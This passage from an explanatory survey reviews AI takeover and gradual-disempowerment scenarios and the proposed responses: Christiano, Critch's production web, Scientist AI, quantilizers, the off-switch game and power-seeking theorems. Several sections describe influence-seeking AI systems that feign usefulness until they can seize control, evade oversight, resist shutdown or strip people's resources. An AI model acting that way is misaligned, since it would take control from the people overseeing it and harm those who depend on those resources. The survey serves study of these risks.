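In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks whether competition will keep favouring the kinds of life that people value. He imagines uploaded minds that can hire specialist software for parts of their own thinking. They start by buying arithmetic, then rent a module that puts their thoughts into words, and eventually pay for software that makes their personal decisions. Minds that prefer to do these things for themselves are outcompeted by minds that don't. The resulting society could be enormously rich without anybody in it being conscious. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but do only drudgery, because anyone who stops to joke or dance gets less done. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that past progress is no good reason to rule them out.

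He then distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". People might lose what they own to more efficient rivals and die out, or they might keep all of it, and even grow richer, while their share of the world's wealth falls towards zero.

A simple example shows how the second can happen. Suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size. The first reinvests everything and doubles every year. The second grows by 80 percent a year, because it spends a fifth of its income on supporting people. After *n* years the second sector's share of the total is

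1.8ⁿ ÷ (1.8ⁿ + 2ⁿ).

| Years | Size of the second sector, compared with the start | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 357 times | 26% |
| 30 | 46 million times | 4% |

No industry on one planet could grow this fast for 30 years, but the same decline would happen more slowly at lower growth rates. If the first sector grew by 10 percent a year and the second by 8 percent, the slower sector's share would take about 57 years to fall to 26 percent.

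People in the second sector have become very rich in anything a factory can make, but the supply of land is limited. If both sectors bid for farmland in proportion to their wealth, the second gets 4 percent of it after 30 years. A falling share of wealth can therefore lead to the first kind of defeat when people need something that can't be manufactured.

The decline also depends on how much is spent on supporting people. If each sector starts with 100 units and the second spends 20 units a year on people, however large the economy becomes, the second sector's share stops falling at about 44 percent. People need roughly the same amount of food and warmth each year, so a growing economy could support them with a shrinking part of its income. That share keeps falling only if people expect more as the economy grows, or if the price of what they need rises with it.

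A tax could also stop the decline. If the state took 5 percent of what the first sector held at the end of each year and gave it to the second, both would grow by 90 percent a year. Bostrom proposes a policy of this kind, which would tax the most efficient activities and subsidise the ones people value. But a country with this tax might have a neighbour without it, whose economy doubles every year. If the two countries started out equal, the taxing country would have about 18 percent of their combined economy after 30 years. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process, by which he means a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. Since an alliance would count, a treaty on a minimum tax might achieve much of this control if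 every large economy joined.

### Getting what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how machine learning might lead to this kind of decline. Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would make a good mayor, because nobody can quickly measure how well he decided.

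As machine learning gets more powerful, the gap between what is measured and what people want widens. An automated police department told to reduce complaints may start by preventing crime, but eventually it also lowers the number by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the systems become too complicated for people to correct without more machine learning, which relies on measures of its own. Christiano doesn't expect a clear moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really will be getting richer for some time. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

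The essay's second part adds systems that seek influence and, like Redwood Research's schemers, do well in training to gain it. They make themselves useful as long as society could recover from their misbehaviour. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves society unable to recover. Some automated systems fail, which disrupts others, and the influence-seekers stop cooperating because they now gain more by controlling what is left. They don't need a shared plan because they all get the same opportunity at once. People could also lose control quietly, for example if generals gave an order one day and nothing happened.

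The two parts need different evidence because the first requires only poor measures and institutions that rely on them, both of which are already common, while the second requires systems with aims of their own. Christiano also wrote that he would expect something closer to a sudden takeover if AI progressed fast enough, which fits the much shorter timescale of his 2026 warning.

### The production web

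The most detailed story about competing firms is in Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build management software, which studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions.

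2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't use it start to fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can soon supply everything the group needs. Critch calls this group the "production web".

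4. One of its firms creates a version of the software that does engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, robots and software have replaced most of the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

5. The firms sell people a great wealth of goods at very low prices. They also begin to pay one another in digital currencies, because banks are too slow, so regulators can no longer follow the money. Courts find it hard to identify any harm, since competition law looks mainly at whether consumers get a good deal.

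6. Production keeps rising, but the boards can no longer tell whether their firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are bad for people, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them.

7. The firms no longer need to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

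Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports, but firms move to countries with looser rules, which grow faster until the strict countries relax theirs. The ending is the same each time. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Anyone who gets distracted catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than keeping one person away. Similarly, shutting down one firm or correcting one AI system would leave the competitive pressure in place, and another firm would take its place.

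The story is weakest between its sixth and seventh steps. Critch writes that the firms' real objectives are opaque sets of numbers, which developers tuned during the software boom because they produced good business results. That makes the firms misaligned in the ordinary sense, and better training might prevent it. If each firm's AI served its shareholders well, it would presumably notice when the shareholders were running out of drinking water and work hard to get them more.

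People could lose control even without badly misaligned systems if firms fail to agree on how closely to oversee their AI. If every board reviews its AI's decisions weekly, one board could switch to monthly reviews and win more contracts. The others would then do the same, although they would all prefer that everyone kept weekly reviews. People would end up with less control even though the AI systems obeyed their instructions throughout. This explains well how boards could lose track of what their firms are doing. It explains the loss of drinking water less well, because water shortages are easy to see and governments have a long history of regulating water. That last step seems to require both systems whose aims are somewhat wrong and people who can't coordinate to correct them.

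### Wild animals and livestock

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution would shape the systems themselves. Natural selection happens wherever things vary, pass on their features, and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers try many versions, build on the successful ones and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems, meaning those that promote their own spread at the expense of others, whether or not they have selfish feelings. Suppose one accounting program makes it easy to move your records to a competitor and another makes it very hard. The second will probably keep more of its customers, and developers will copy it.

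The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI systems are more like livestock than wild animals. Selection in the wild favors animals that look after themselves, but a farmer chooses which sheep breed and usually prefers docile ones. Developers likewise choose which systems to copy, so they can select for obedience as long as they remain in charge.

This is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce selfish machines. It helps less with the production web, because the developers who do the breeding are also competing. A developer who breeds a slightly safer but much slower system may go out of business, as a farmer might with gentle chickens that hardly lay. Obedience also doesn't limit how much land a population takes up. Cattle are docile, yet grazing land and feed crops for livestock take up most of the world's farmland, because people pay for meat and milk.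 A population of obedient AI systems could expand in the same way for whoever was paying, so it matters who the customers are.

### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society has served people reasonably well partly because it has needed them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply because institutions depend on them. Firms, for example, have needed people both to make things and to buy them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy.

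AI weakens that dependence before it can do every job. Firms can copy a trained system for the cost of the computers, and they don't pay a minimum wage or social security contributions for it. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will spend years training for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Rulers have to take into account that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. With automated police and tax revenue from AI companies, a government would have less reason to worry about what its citizens thought. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Moravec used Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as encouraging examples, because they had spread their oil wealth widely and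 provided free health care and education. These views can both be right, since people can be comfortable without having much say in how they are governed.

Norway complicates the comparison because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may therefore survive a large new source of income. But Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on their work, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government needed neither their taxes nor their work.

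Culture has always needed people to spread it, so an ideology that killed all its followers would die out with them. That limit disappears if AI systems come to write, share and respond to most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

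The paper applies its distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment to all three areas. In culture, relative disempowerment might resemble the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. In politics, crime could fall and services improve while elections made less and less difference. Absolute disempowerment would mean a culture that people couldn't understand or that worked against them, and a state that treated them as a nuisance.

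The authors argue that these areas may not keep one another in check. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would become dependent on the government just as it was becoming less dependent on them. The authors still favour taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may decide or own, but they expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries and companies would gain by evading them. They also want better measurements, such as the share of the economy that AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions that it makes. These would help test the argument, which so far rests mostly on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons.

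### Would people still own the firms?

All these scenarios assume that people coordinate poorly, that AI systems come to make most spending decisions, and that governments can manage without their citizens' work and taxes. An obvious objection to the second assumption is that firms have owners. If people own both sectors in the example above, they lose nothing when the first overtakes the second, because they can sell some of the first sector's assets whenever they like and spend the money on food.

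Ownership would protect people who own enough and can use what they own. Christiano imagines investors who are wealthy on paper but surrounded by advisers who mislead them about what their money is achieving. This would be a serious loss of influence, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone poor. Owners are much more likely to lose control over what their firms do than to be misled about whether they can feed themselves, because they can check fairly easily whether a dividend has arrived and whether it will buy food.

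But many people own very little, so for them the objection depends on a scheme such as Albus's trusts or Moravec's pension from birth. A government would have to set up such a scheme while ordinary people still had the power to demand it.

Owners could also lose their property. Bostrom points out that powerful AI systems might steal it openly or lobby governments for laws in their favour. If this led to fighting, he thinks each side would probably include both people and machines, and some people might strike a good bargain with the winners. Kulveit and colleagues give a more peaceful precedent, taken from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But they didn't starve, and many of their families stayed rich for generations, so the precedent is better evidence that owners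 would lose influence than that they would lose their livelihood.

Firms without human owners may be the greatest threat to people who own firms. A firm that pays its shareholders a fifth of its income is in the position of the second sector, while a firm owned by an AI system can reinvest everything. Human ownership therefore depends heavily on whether the law lets AI systems own property, and on whether every major economy has the same rule. Moravec thought voters would have no reason to give robots a vote, but Critch and Tsimerman imagine how it could happen. In their scenario, robots make patient and attentive friends, and many people come to believe that robots are conscious and that owning them is slavery. One country after another gives robots legal rights. Robots then work for their own income, stand for office and outnumber human voters, so people can no longer win an election to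 change the rules.

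## The view that design can avoid the scenario, or that it will not arise

Critch, Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that would act on almost any AI systems people built. Other researchers think people can avoid the outcome. Some think the danger comes from certain designs, which developers can choose not to build. Others expect institutions and slow adoption to keep people in control whichever designs developers choose.

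*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), first published in Japanese in 2018, treats design as a point where possible futures diverge. Takahashi expects autonomous agents to acquire computers and sensors because these improve predictions, which help with almost any goal. Whether a single superintelligence could come to dominate everyone else may then depend on whether designers can limit this tendency.

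### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started from the tasks people would want superintelligent systems to do, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft. Each task has a result, a deadline and a budget. Drexler therefore described "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks and together can do anything a general agent could. One service develops new services. AI research could still speed up enormously, as in Good's intelligence explosion, with one system designing chips while another tested training methods. But no single system would have to redesign itself or pursue aims in the wider world.

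The argument relies on Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which implies that a superintelligence could have the goal of translating one sentence. A translation system has no use for a second data centre. Trying to get one would waste computing power, so developers who want the system to be fast and cheap would train it not to try. A small goal is not enough by itself to stop a system from using more resources, because a machine like Bostrom's, which makes 32 paperclips, can keep inspecting its work. Drexler's services also have limited time and resources, so the inspections end when these run out.

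On the power grid, one service could forecast tomorrow's demand, another could propose a schedule for the power stations, and a third could check whether the schedule would leave any customers without power. Engineers would decide whether to build new stations. New stations would be no use to the scheduling service, because its work would finish each evening.

Drexler also expects services to check one another, since deceiving people would require all of them to cooperate. Such checking works best when many services with different training and information take part, and when one honest critic is enough to expose a plan. If five critics each have an independent 80 percent chance of noticing a flaw, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). Five copies of the same model might all miss the same flaws, in which case they would miss one in five, the same as a single critic.

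AI has developed partly as Drexler expected. Companies train a model and then run fixed copies of it on separate tasks. But he thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to provide very different services. A single language model now translates, writes software and gives advice. Whether such a model has a bounded task depends largely on its instructions and permissions, which a customer can change in a few minutes.

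Drexler concedes that comprehensive services would make it easier to build dangerous general agents, and he expects somebody to build them unless others prevent it. He hopes that advanced services would by then provide strong defences. He also calls agents with open-ended aims, such as making as much money as possible, a particularly difficult problem. Organisations that use bounded services can still have unlimited ambitions. The design is therefore a good answer to the single scheming machine of the early studies, but a much weaker one to Critch's production web, where firms would buy bounded services to expand without limit.

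### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without acting in it. It could help researchers form hypotheses and build safer AI, and it could also check the actions of AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

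The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor might return 0.05.

Its training would differ from a language model's in two ways. First, developers would separate established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from things people have said. The sentence "I don't want to die" would enter the data as the fact that a certain person wrote it, so the predictor would learn to explain why people write such things, whereas a language model learns to write them itself. Second, developers would never reward the predictor for what happens after they release a prediction. A predictor rewarded for the later success of its forecasts might learn to influence events, which LawZero compares to a footballer who predicts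 that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true.

Separate code, called a "guardrail", would decide whether to release each answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55 percent chance of working and estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. That risk of harm is far too high, so the system withholds the figure. The same check could block an action proposed by another company's agent.

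Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, list the accumulation of resources among the harms that such a guardrail could look for. Developers would specify a level of economic, computational or political concentration that the system must not bring about. The paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add more than an acceptable amount of risk even with the guardrail in place:

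P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly generated ones with a similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false judgments that fit together. In their example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial exchanges with each of 100 users. If each misjudgment had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, which would be a poor assumption because the same network makes every judgment and one fault could affect them all. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards the predictor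 for causing harm. But nobody can calculate either number directly, so the theorem is most useful for stating what developers would have to establish. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

LawZero is still far from testing this on a powerful system. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for existing models. That month, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). LawZero's research page lists papers but no released model, and it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

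### Agents with a limited appetite

Some tasks seem to need an agent, so other researchers have looked for ways to limit what agents pursue, or at least to make them stop when people ask.

Designers could try to avoid the scenario by penalizing an agent for gaining power. Alex Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility preservation, a method that subtracts a penalty from an agent's score when an action changes how well it could achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose a new reserve station would add 5 points to a grid controller's score but change its ability to achieve other goals by 8 points. With the penalty at full weight, the total is −3 and the controller doesn't build the station; at half weight, the total is +1 and it does. Designers therefore have to choose a weight that stops harmful expansion without stopping useful work, and a company under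 pressure from competitors would be tempted to set it low.

Another way is to give the agent a reason to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot that is unsure whether people would like what it plans to do. Suppose the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to them and a 40 percent chance of costing them 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If the robot waits for someone who always stops bad plans and allows good ones, the average rises to 6. If that person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

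6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e,

so the robot does better by waiting as long as the person errs less than 40 percent of the time. But if the robot is 90 percent sure that its plan is good, it should wait only for someone who errs less than 10 percent of the time. This gives people the least protection from a robot that is confident and wrong. The design also requires a robot that aims at what people want in the first place, which is hard to ensure through training.

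### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), the mathematician Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler way to limit an agent. A maximiser searches for the action with the highest expected score, which may be an extreme one that nobody foresaw. A quantilizer starts from ordinary actions, such as those a human operator might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random.

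With q = 10 percent, the actions that remain become ten times as probable as before, and none becomes more probable than that. So whatever harm ordinary behaviour causes on average,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of ordinary behaviour) ÷ q.

Suppose one in a million of the plans that human grid operators draw up would permanently cut off a village. If such a plan got the highest score, a maximiser would choose it every time, while a quantilizer would choose it much less often.

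| Fraction q | Share of ordinary plans that its choice beats, on average | Highest chance of cutting off a village, per plan | Average time between such plans, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 270 years |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 27 years |
| 0.1% | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |

The designer doesn't need to know which plans are harmful, only that ordinary operators rarely choose them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple. It adds that somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, here by choosing *q*.

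The method also helps against false rewards like those from the delusion box. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a quantilizer that first explores every situation it can reach and then picks at random among those where it saw a high reward. If 100 situations appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, and one of them does so only because a broken sensor always shows 1, a maximiser would choose that one. The quantilizer would choose it only 1 percent of the time.

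The protection depends on which behaviour counts as ordinary. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes a quantilizer that gives every possible outcome the same initial probability. If most possible outcomes require control of the grid, a random choice among the best of them will usually require it too. The limit also weakens quickly when the agent chooses one step at a time. With q = 10 percent, a harmful sequence of ten steps could become up to 10¹⁰ times as probable as in ordinary behaviour. To avoid this, the agent would have to choose whole plans, and designers would need a good model of the plans people make. For very ambitious tasks, such as designing a new kind of power station, there may be almost no ordinary plans that succeed.

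### Why people build agents anyway

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to a person. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI agents would outcompete such "tool" AI.

Gwern's economic argument is that waiting for a person slows the work. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a person needs three minutes to approve each one, or 150 minutes in total. If the software takes two minutes per step, the job takes 250 minutes, and approval takes up 60 percent of that time. If faster software takes ten seconds per step, the job takes 158 minutes, and approval takes up 95 percent. Better software therefore makes it more tempting to remove the person. Takahashi similarly expects companies to value machines by how long they can work without instructions.

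Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem will learn more than one for which people make these choices. If so, a company that refuses to build agents will also have worse tools.

The consumer products of 2026 support the economic argument. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that their users connect. Fortune reported in December that the company had opened them to $20-a-month subscribers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's agent, Muse, within a month and a half, CNA reported in October. Even LawZero, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agentic extensions of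 its predictor as a direction of current research.

But most of what people ask of these products is limited. An agent that books a holiday needs permission to spend some money, and its task ends when it has the tickets. The popularity of such agents is strong evidence that developers will build systems that act, but only weak evidence that they will build agents with unlimited goals. Goals are less likely to stay limited in agents that run businesses, because an owner who wants more profit every year has little reason to tell an agent when to stop. Limiting agents' goals would then protect people only if nearly every developer did it, or if the limited agents could restrain the others.

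### Institutions and slow adoption

The case for relying on institutions doesn't depend on any particular design succeeding. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places it within a broader "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without ending civilisation. They also expect people to keep a place in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

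The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to use it well. The last step usually takes longest. Factories needed almost 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain their workers. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to transform the economy, with especially slow adoption in areas where mistakes can kill people.

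Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has. A brilliant grid controller can't build anything if its permissions cover only the existing stations and a person has to sign every contract. Operators can also add audits, automatic cut-offs and independent monitoring, and the two expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control. They think a system that followed orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone let it run something important. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would give a clumsy paperclip maximiser a factory, but it is less reassuring about a system planning a treacherous turn.

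The newest version of the argument accepts that progress in 2026 has been much faster than many people expected. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still expect changes in people and organisations to set the pace, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that a computer can check and more open-ended tasks. That gap matters for takeover because negotiating with suppliers or winning over a government is much closer to the open-ended kind.

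They also call for institutional reform and more work on society's resilience to AI, so they don't promise that present institutions will be good enough. Faster AI progress leaves less time for reform.

### Whether competition would remove the brakes

People who expect a takeover or a gradual loss of control mostly accept that organisations have been slow to adopt new technology, but they doubt this will last once slow organisations have to compete with fast ones.

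The importance of competition depends on how much caution slows a firm's growth. If a firm that skips safety reviews grows 10 percent faster each year than a careful rival, its relative size doubles in about seven years. With a 1 percent advantage, this takes about 70 years. A government that needs ten years to pass and enforce a rule would be too late in the first case but have plenty of time in the second.

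Careless firms may also do worse than careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the market leader, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its permits in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and later closed its robotaxi business. Competition rewarded caution in this case because the harm was easy to see and to trace to one company. It would reward caution less reliably in the production web, where the damage builds up gradually across many firms.

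Drexler adds that competition affects some decisions more than others. Traders and soldiers may have to let machines react for them because a person would be too slow. But a board deciding whether to build a factory can take a week to compare advice from several AI systems, so it loses little by making the decision itself. This seems right if the board understands the advice and its rivals also take a week, but the governments in *AI 2027* don't trust each other to wait.

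Slow adoption also delays new firms less than existing ones. Owners of old factories had to rebuild them for electric motors, but a company that starts with AI managers has no human departments to reorganise. It would still need land, permits and equipment, and doubts about robots and supply chains are further reasons to expect delays.

AI companies face the fewest delays in adopting AI, because they can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works, without finding a customer or asking a regulator for a licence. If that research produced the sudden jump that Byrnes expects, a superintelligence could exist before hospitals and power companies had decided whether to use its predecessor. Their slow adoption would then leave them with less experience of AI and fewer defences against it. Rules that apply only when a company sells a model would come too late, so oversight would have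 to cover what AI companies do with their models before release.

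## Does having a goal lead a system to seek resources?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that a machine with almost any goal would gather resources. If so, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would become dangerous once it is capable enough, whereas otherwise people could make many mistakes in choosing or training a goal and still be safe. Since 2016, several researchers have tried to prove parts of the argument mathematically, and philosophers have asked how much the proofs establish.

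### When an agent strips a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe divided into separate regions, each in some state, such as "covered in farms" or "covered in solar panels". At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its actions change the region's state, and they can use up resources or produce new ones, which the agent can use in any region. The agent scores each region's final state and always follows the strategy with the highest total score.

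Suppose people live in a region where nothing that happens changes the agent's score. Every optimal strategy takes resources from that region if three conditions hold.

1. The agent has some way of taking resources that pays for itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". A solar panel, for example, takes energy to make but later returns more than that.

2. The agent can begin with resources that it isn't using elsewhere at the time.

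3. What it gains lets it achieve a better result in the other regions than it could achieve without taking anything.

If only the first two conditions hold, the agent neither gains nor loses by taking the resources, so some optimal strategies include taking them.

The result also covers an agent that cares about the region a little. Let *u* be the best score it can get elsewhere without the region's resources, *v* the score it can get elsewhere with them, and Δ the most that the region's own state can add to or subtract from its total. Every optimal strategy then takes something if

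v > u + Δ.

Suppose the agent can score 100 points outside a certain valley without using the valley's energy, and 130 with it. If the valley's condition can add at most 20 points to its score, the agent takes the energy, because 130 is more than the 120 it could get by leaving the valley alone. If the valley's condition can add up to 50 points, the theorem doesn't settle what the agent does.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits and the agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If a region of 100 bits doesn't count toward the agent's goal and there are at least 100 zeros elsewhere, the agent burns at least 99 of the 100. If the region does count, the agent leaves at most one 0 there, and the rest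 of the bits end up as 1s or burnt. In both cases, anyone living in the region who liked the old pattern would lose it.

The theorem implies only that the agent takes something, and putting panels on a few roofs in the valley would count. Whether the agent takes everything depends on whether each further unit still helps it elsewhere. In the toy world each unit does, because there are plenty of zeros.

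Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful machine could use the resources of both space and the Earth. They are answering the common objection that such a machine would leave people alone because space contains far more energy than the Earth. It would spare the Earth only if taking the Earth's resources used up more than the machine gained, and a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, about as much energy as a person eats. They expect the machine to trade with people only while it gains more from trade than from force.

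The agent in this model knows everything about its world and can calculate the best strategy. It also stands outside the world, so nothing can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both limits. They think a less perfect agent would still strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but their theorems can't show when a real system would start doing this.

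### Power as an average over many goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what reward-maximising agents would do if nobody knew what they were rewarded for. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. An optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that earns as much reward as possible.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent in a given state could do on average across many possible reward functions:

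POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here *s* is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward for being there. V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, with later rewards reduced by the factor γ, as in the formula for the return. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change which state it is in now, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

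Suppose an agent can go either to a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or to a hub. From the hub it can move to any of three end states, where it also stays forever. The reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. An agent in the shutdown state gets whatever reward is there, so the power of that state is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent at the hub can pick the best of three, so the hub's power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

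One of the four end states is shutdown, and the other three lie beyond the hub. Each is equally likely to be the best, so a very patient agent will go to the hub three times in four. This doesn't depend on how large the rewards are. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the highest lands on shutdown in six of them and beyond the hub in the other 18.

A less patient agent also cares about the reward at the hub itself, because it has to spend a step there. With weight 1 − γ on that step and γ on everything afterwards, the chance that it prefers the hub is

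(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

An agent that cares only about its next step goes to the hub half the time, and one with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 goes there 72.5 percent of the time. The number of end states matters more than the agent's patience. With 99 end states beyond the hub, a very patient agent would avoid shutdown 99 percent of the time.

Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for a large class of environments. They count an action as optimal for "most" reward functions if, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour that action as favour the alternative. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Patient optimal players therefore tend to stay alive even under reward functions unrelated to the game's normal score.

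However, the state with more power isn't always the best one to go to. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one road leads to a junction with several end states and another leads to just two of them. The junction has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but the other road is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because the junction is usually a detour.

Keeping options open can also be harmless. The three-in-four example has no people in it, so the agent doesn't have to take land from anybody. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would take it from someone else.

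Turner and colleagues also warn that policies learned through training are rarely optimal. For example, a hub might lead to three end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An optimal agent could reach all three, but a system in training would almost certainly find only one, so a hub with two easily reached end states would give it more power in practice. They expect their main conclusions to extend to agents that aren't optimal, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

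### A machine that declines to build a stronger one

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans analyzes the paperclip story using a model of an economy without laws, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In this model, an AI takes all resources if it is stronger than every person and would still benefit from the last unit available. Today's paperclip factory has no use for wheat, so it would stop well before that point, but an AI that invented ways to make paperclips from more and more materials might not stop.

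The AI starts out weak and has to spend resources to become stronger. Suppose people's strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each person owns an equal share of 1 unit of resources. An AI of strength *s* can then take the *s* units owned by weaker people. If reaching strength *s* uses 0.4*s*² units, each increase in strength brings in more than it uses, so the AI becomes the strongest of all, takes the full unit and has 0.6 left after subtracting what it spent. If reaching strength *s* uses *s*² units, increases beyond *s* = 0.5 use more than they bring in, so the AI stops there and leaves the stronger half of people alone. The AI also has to take enough from the weakest people to build the strength it needs to rob the next ones.

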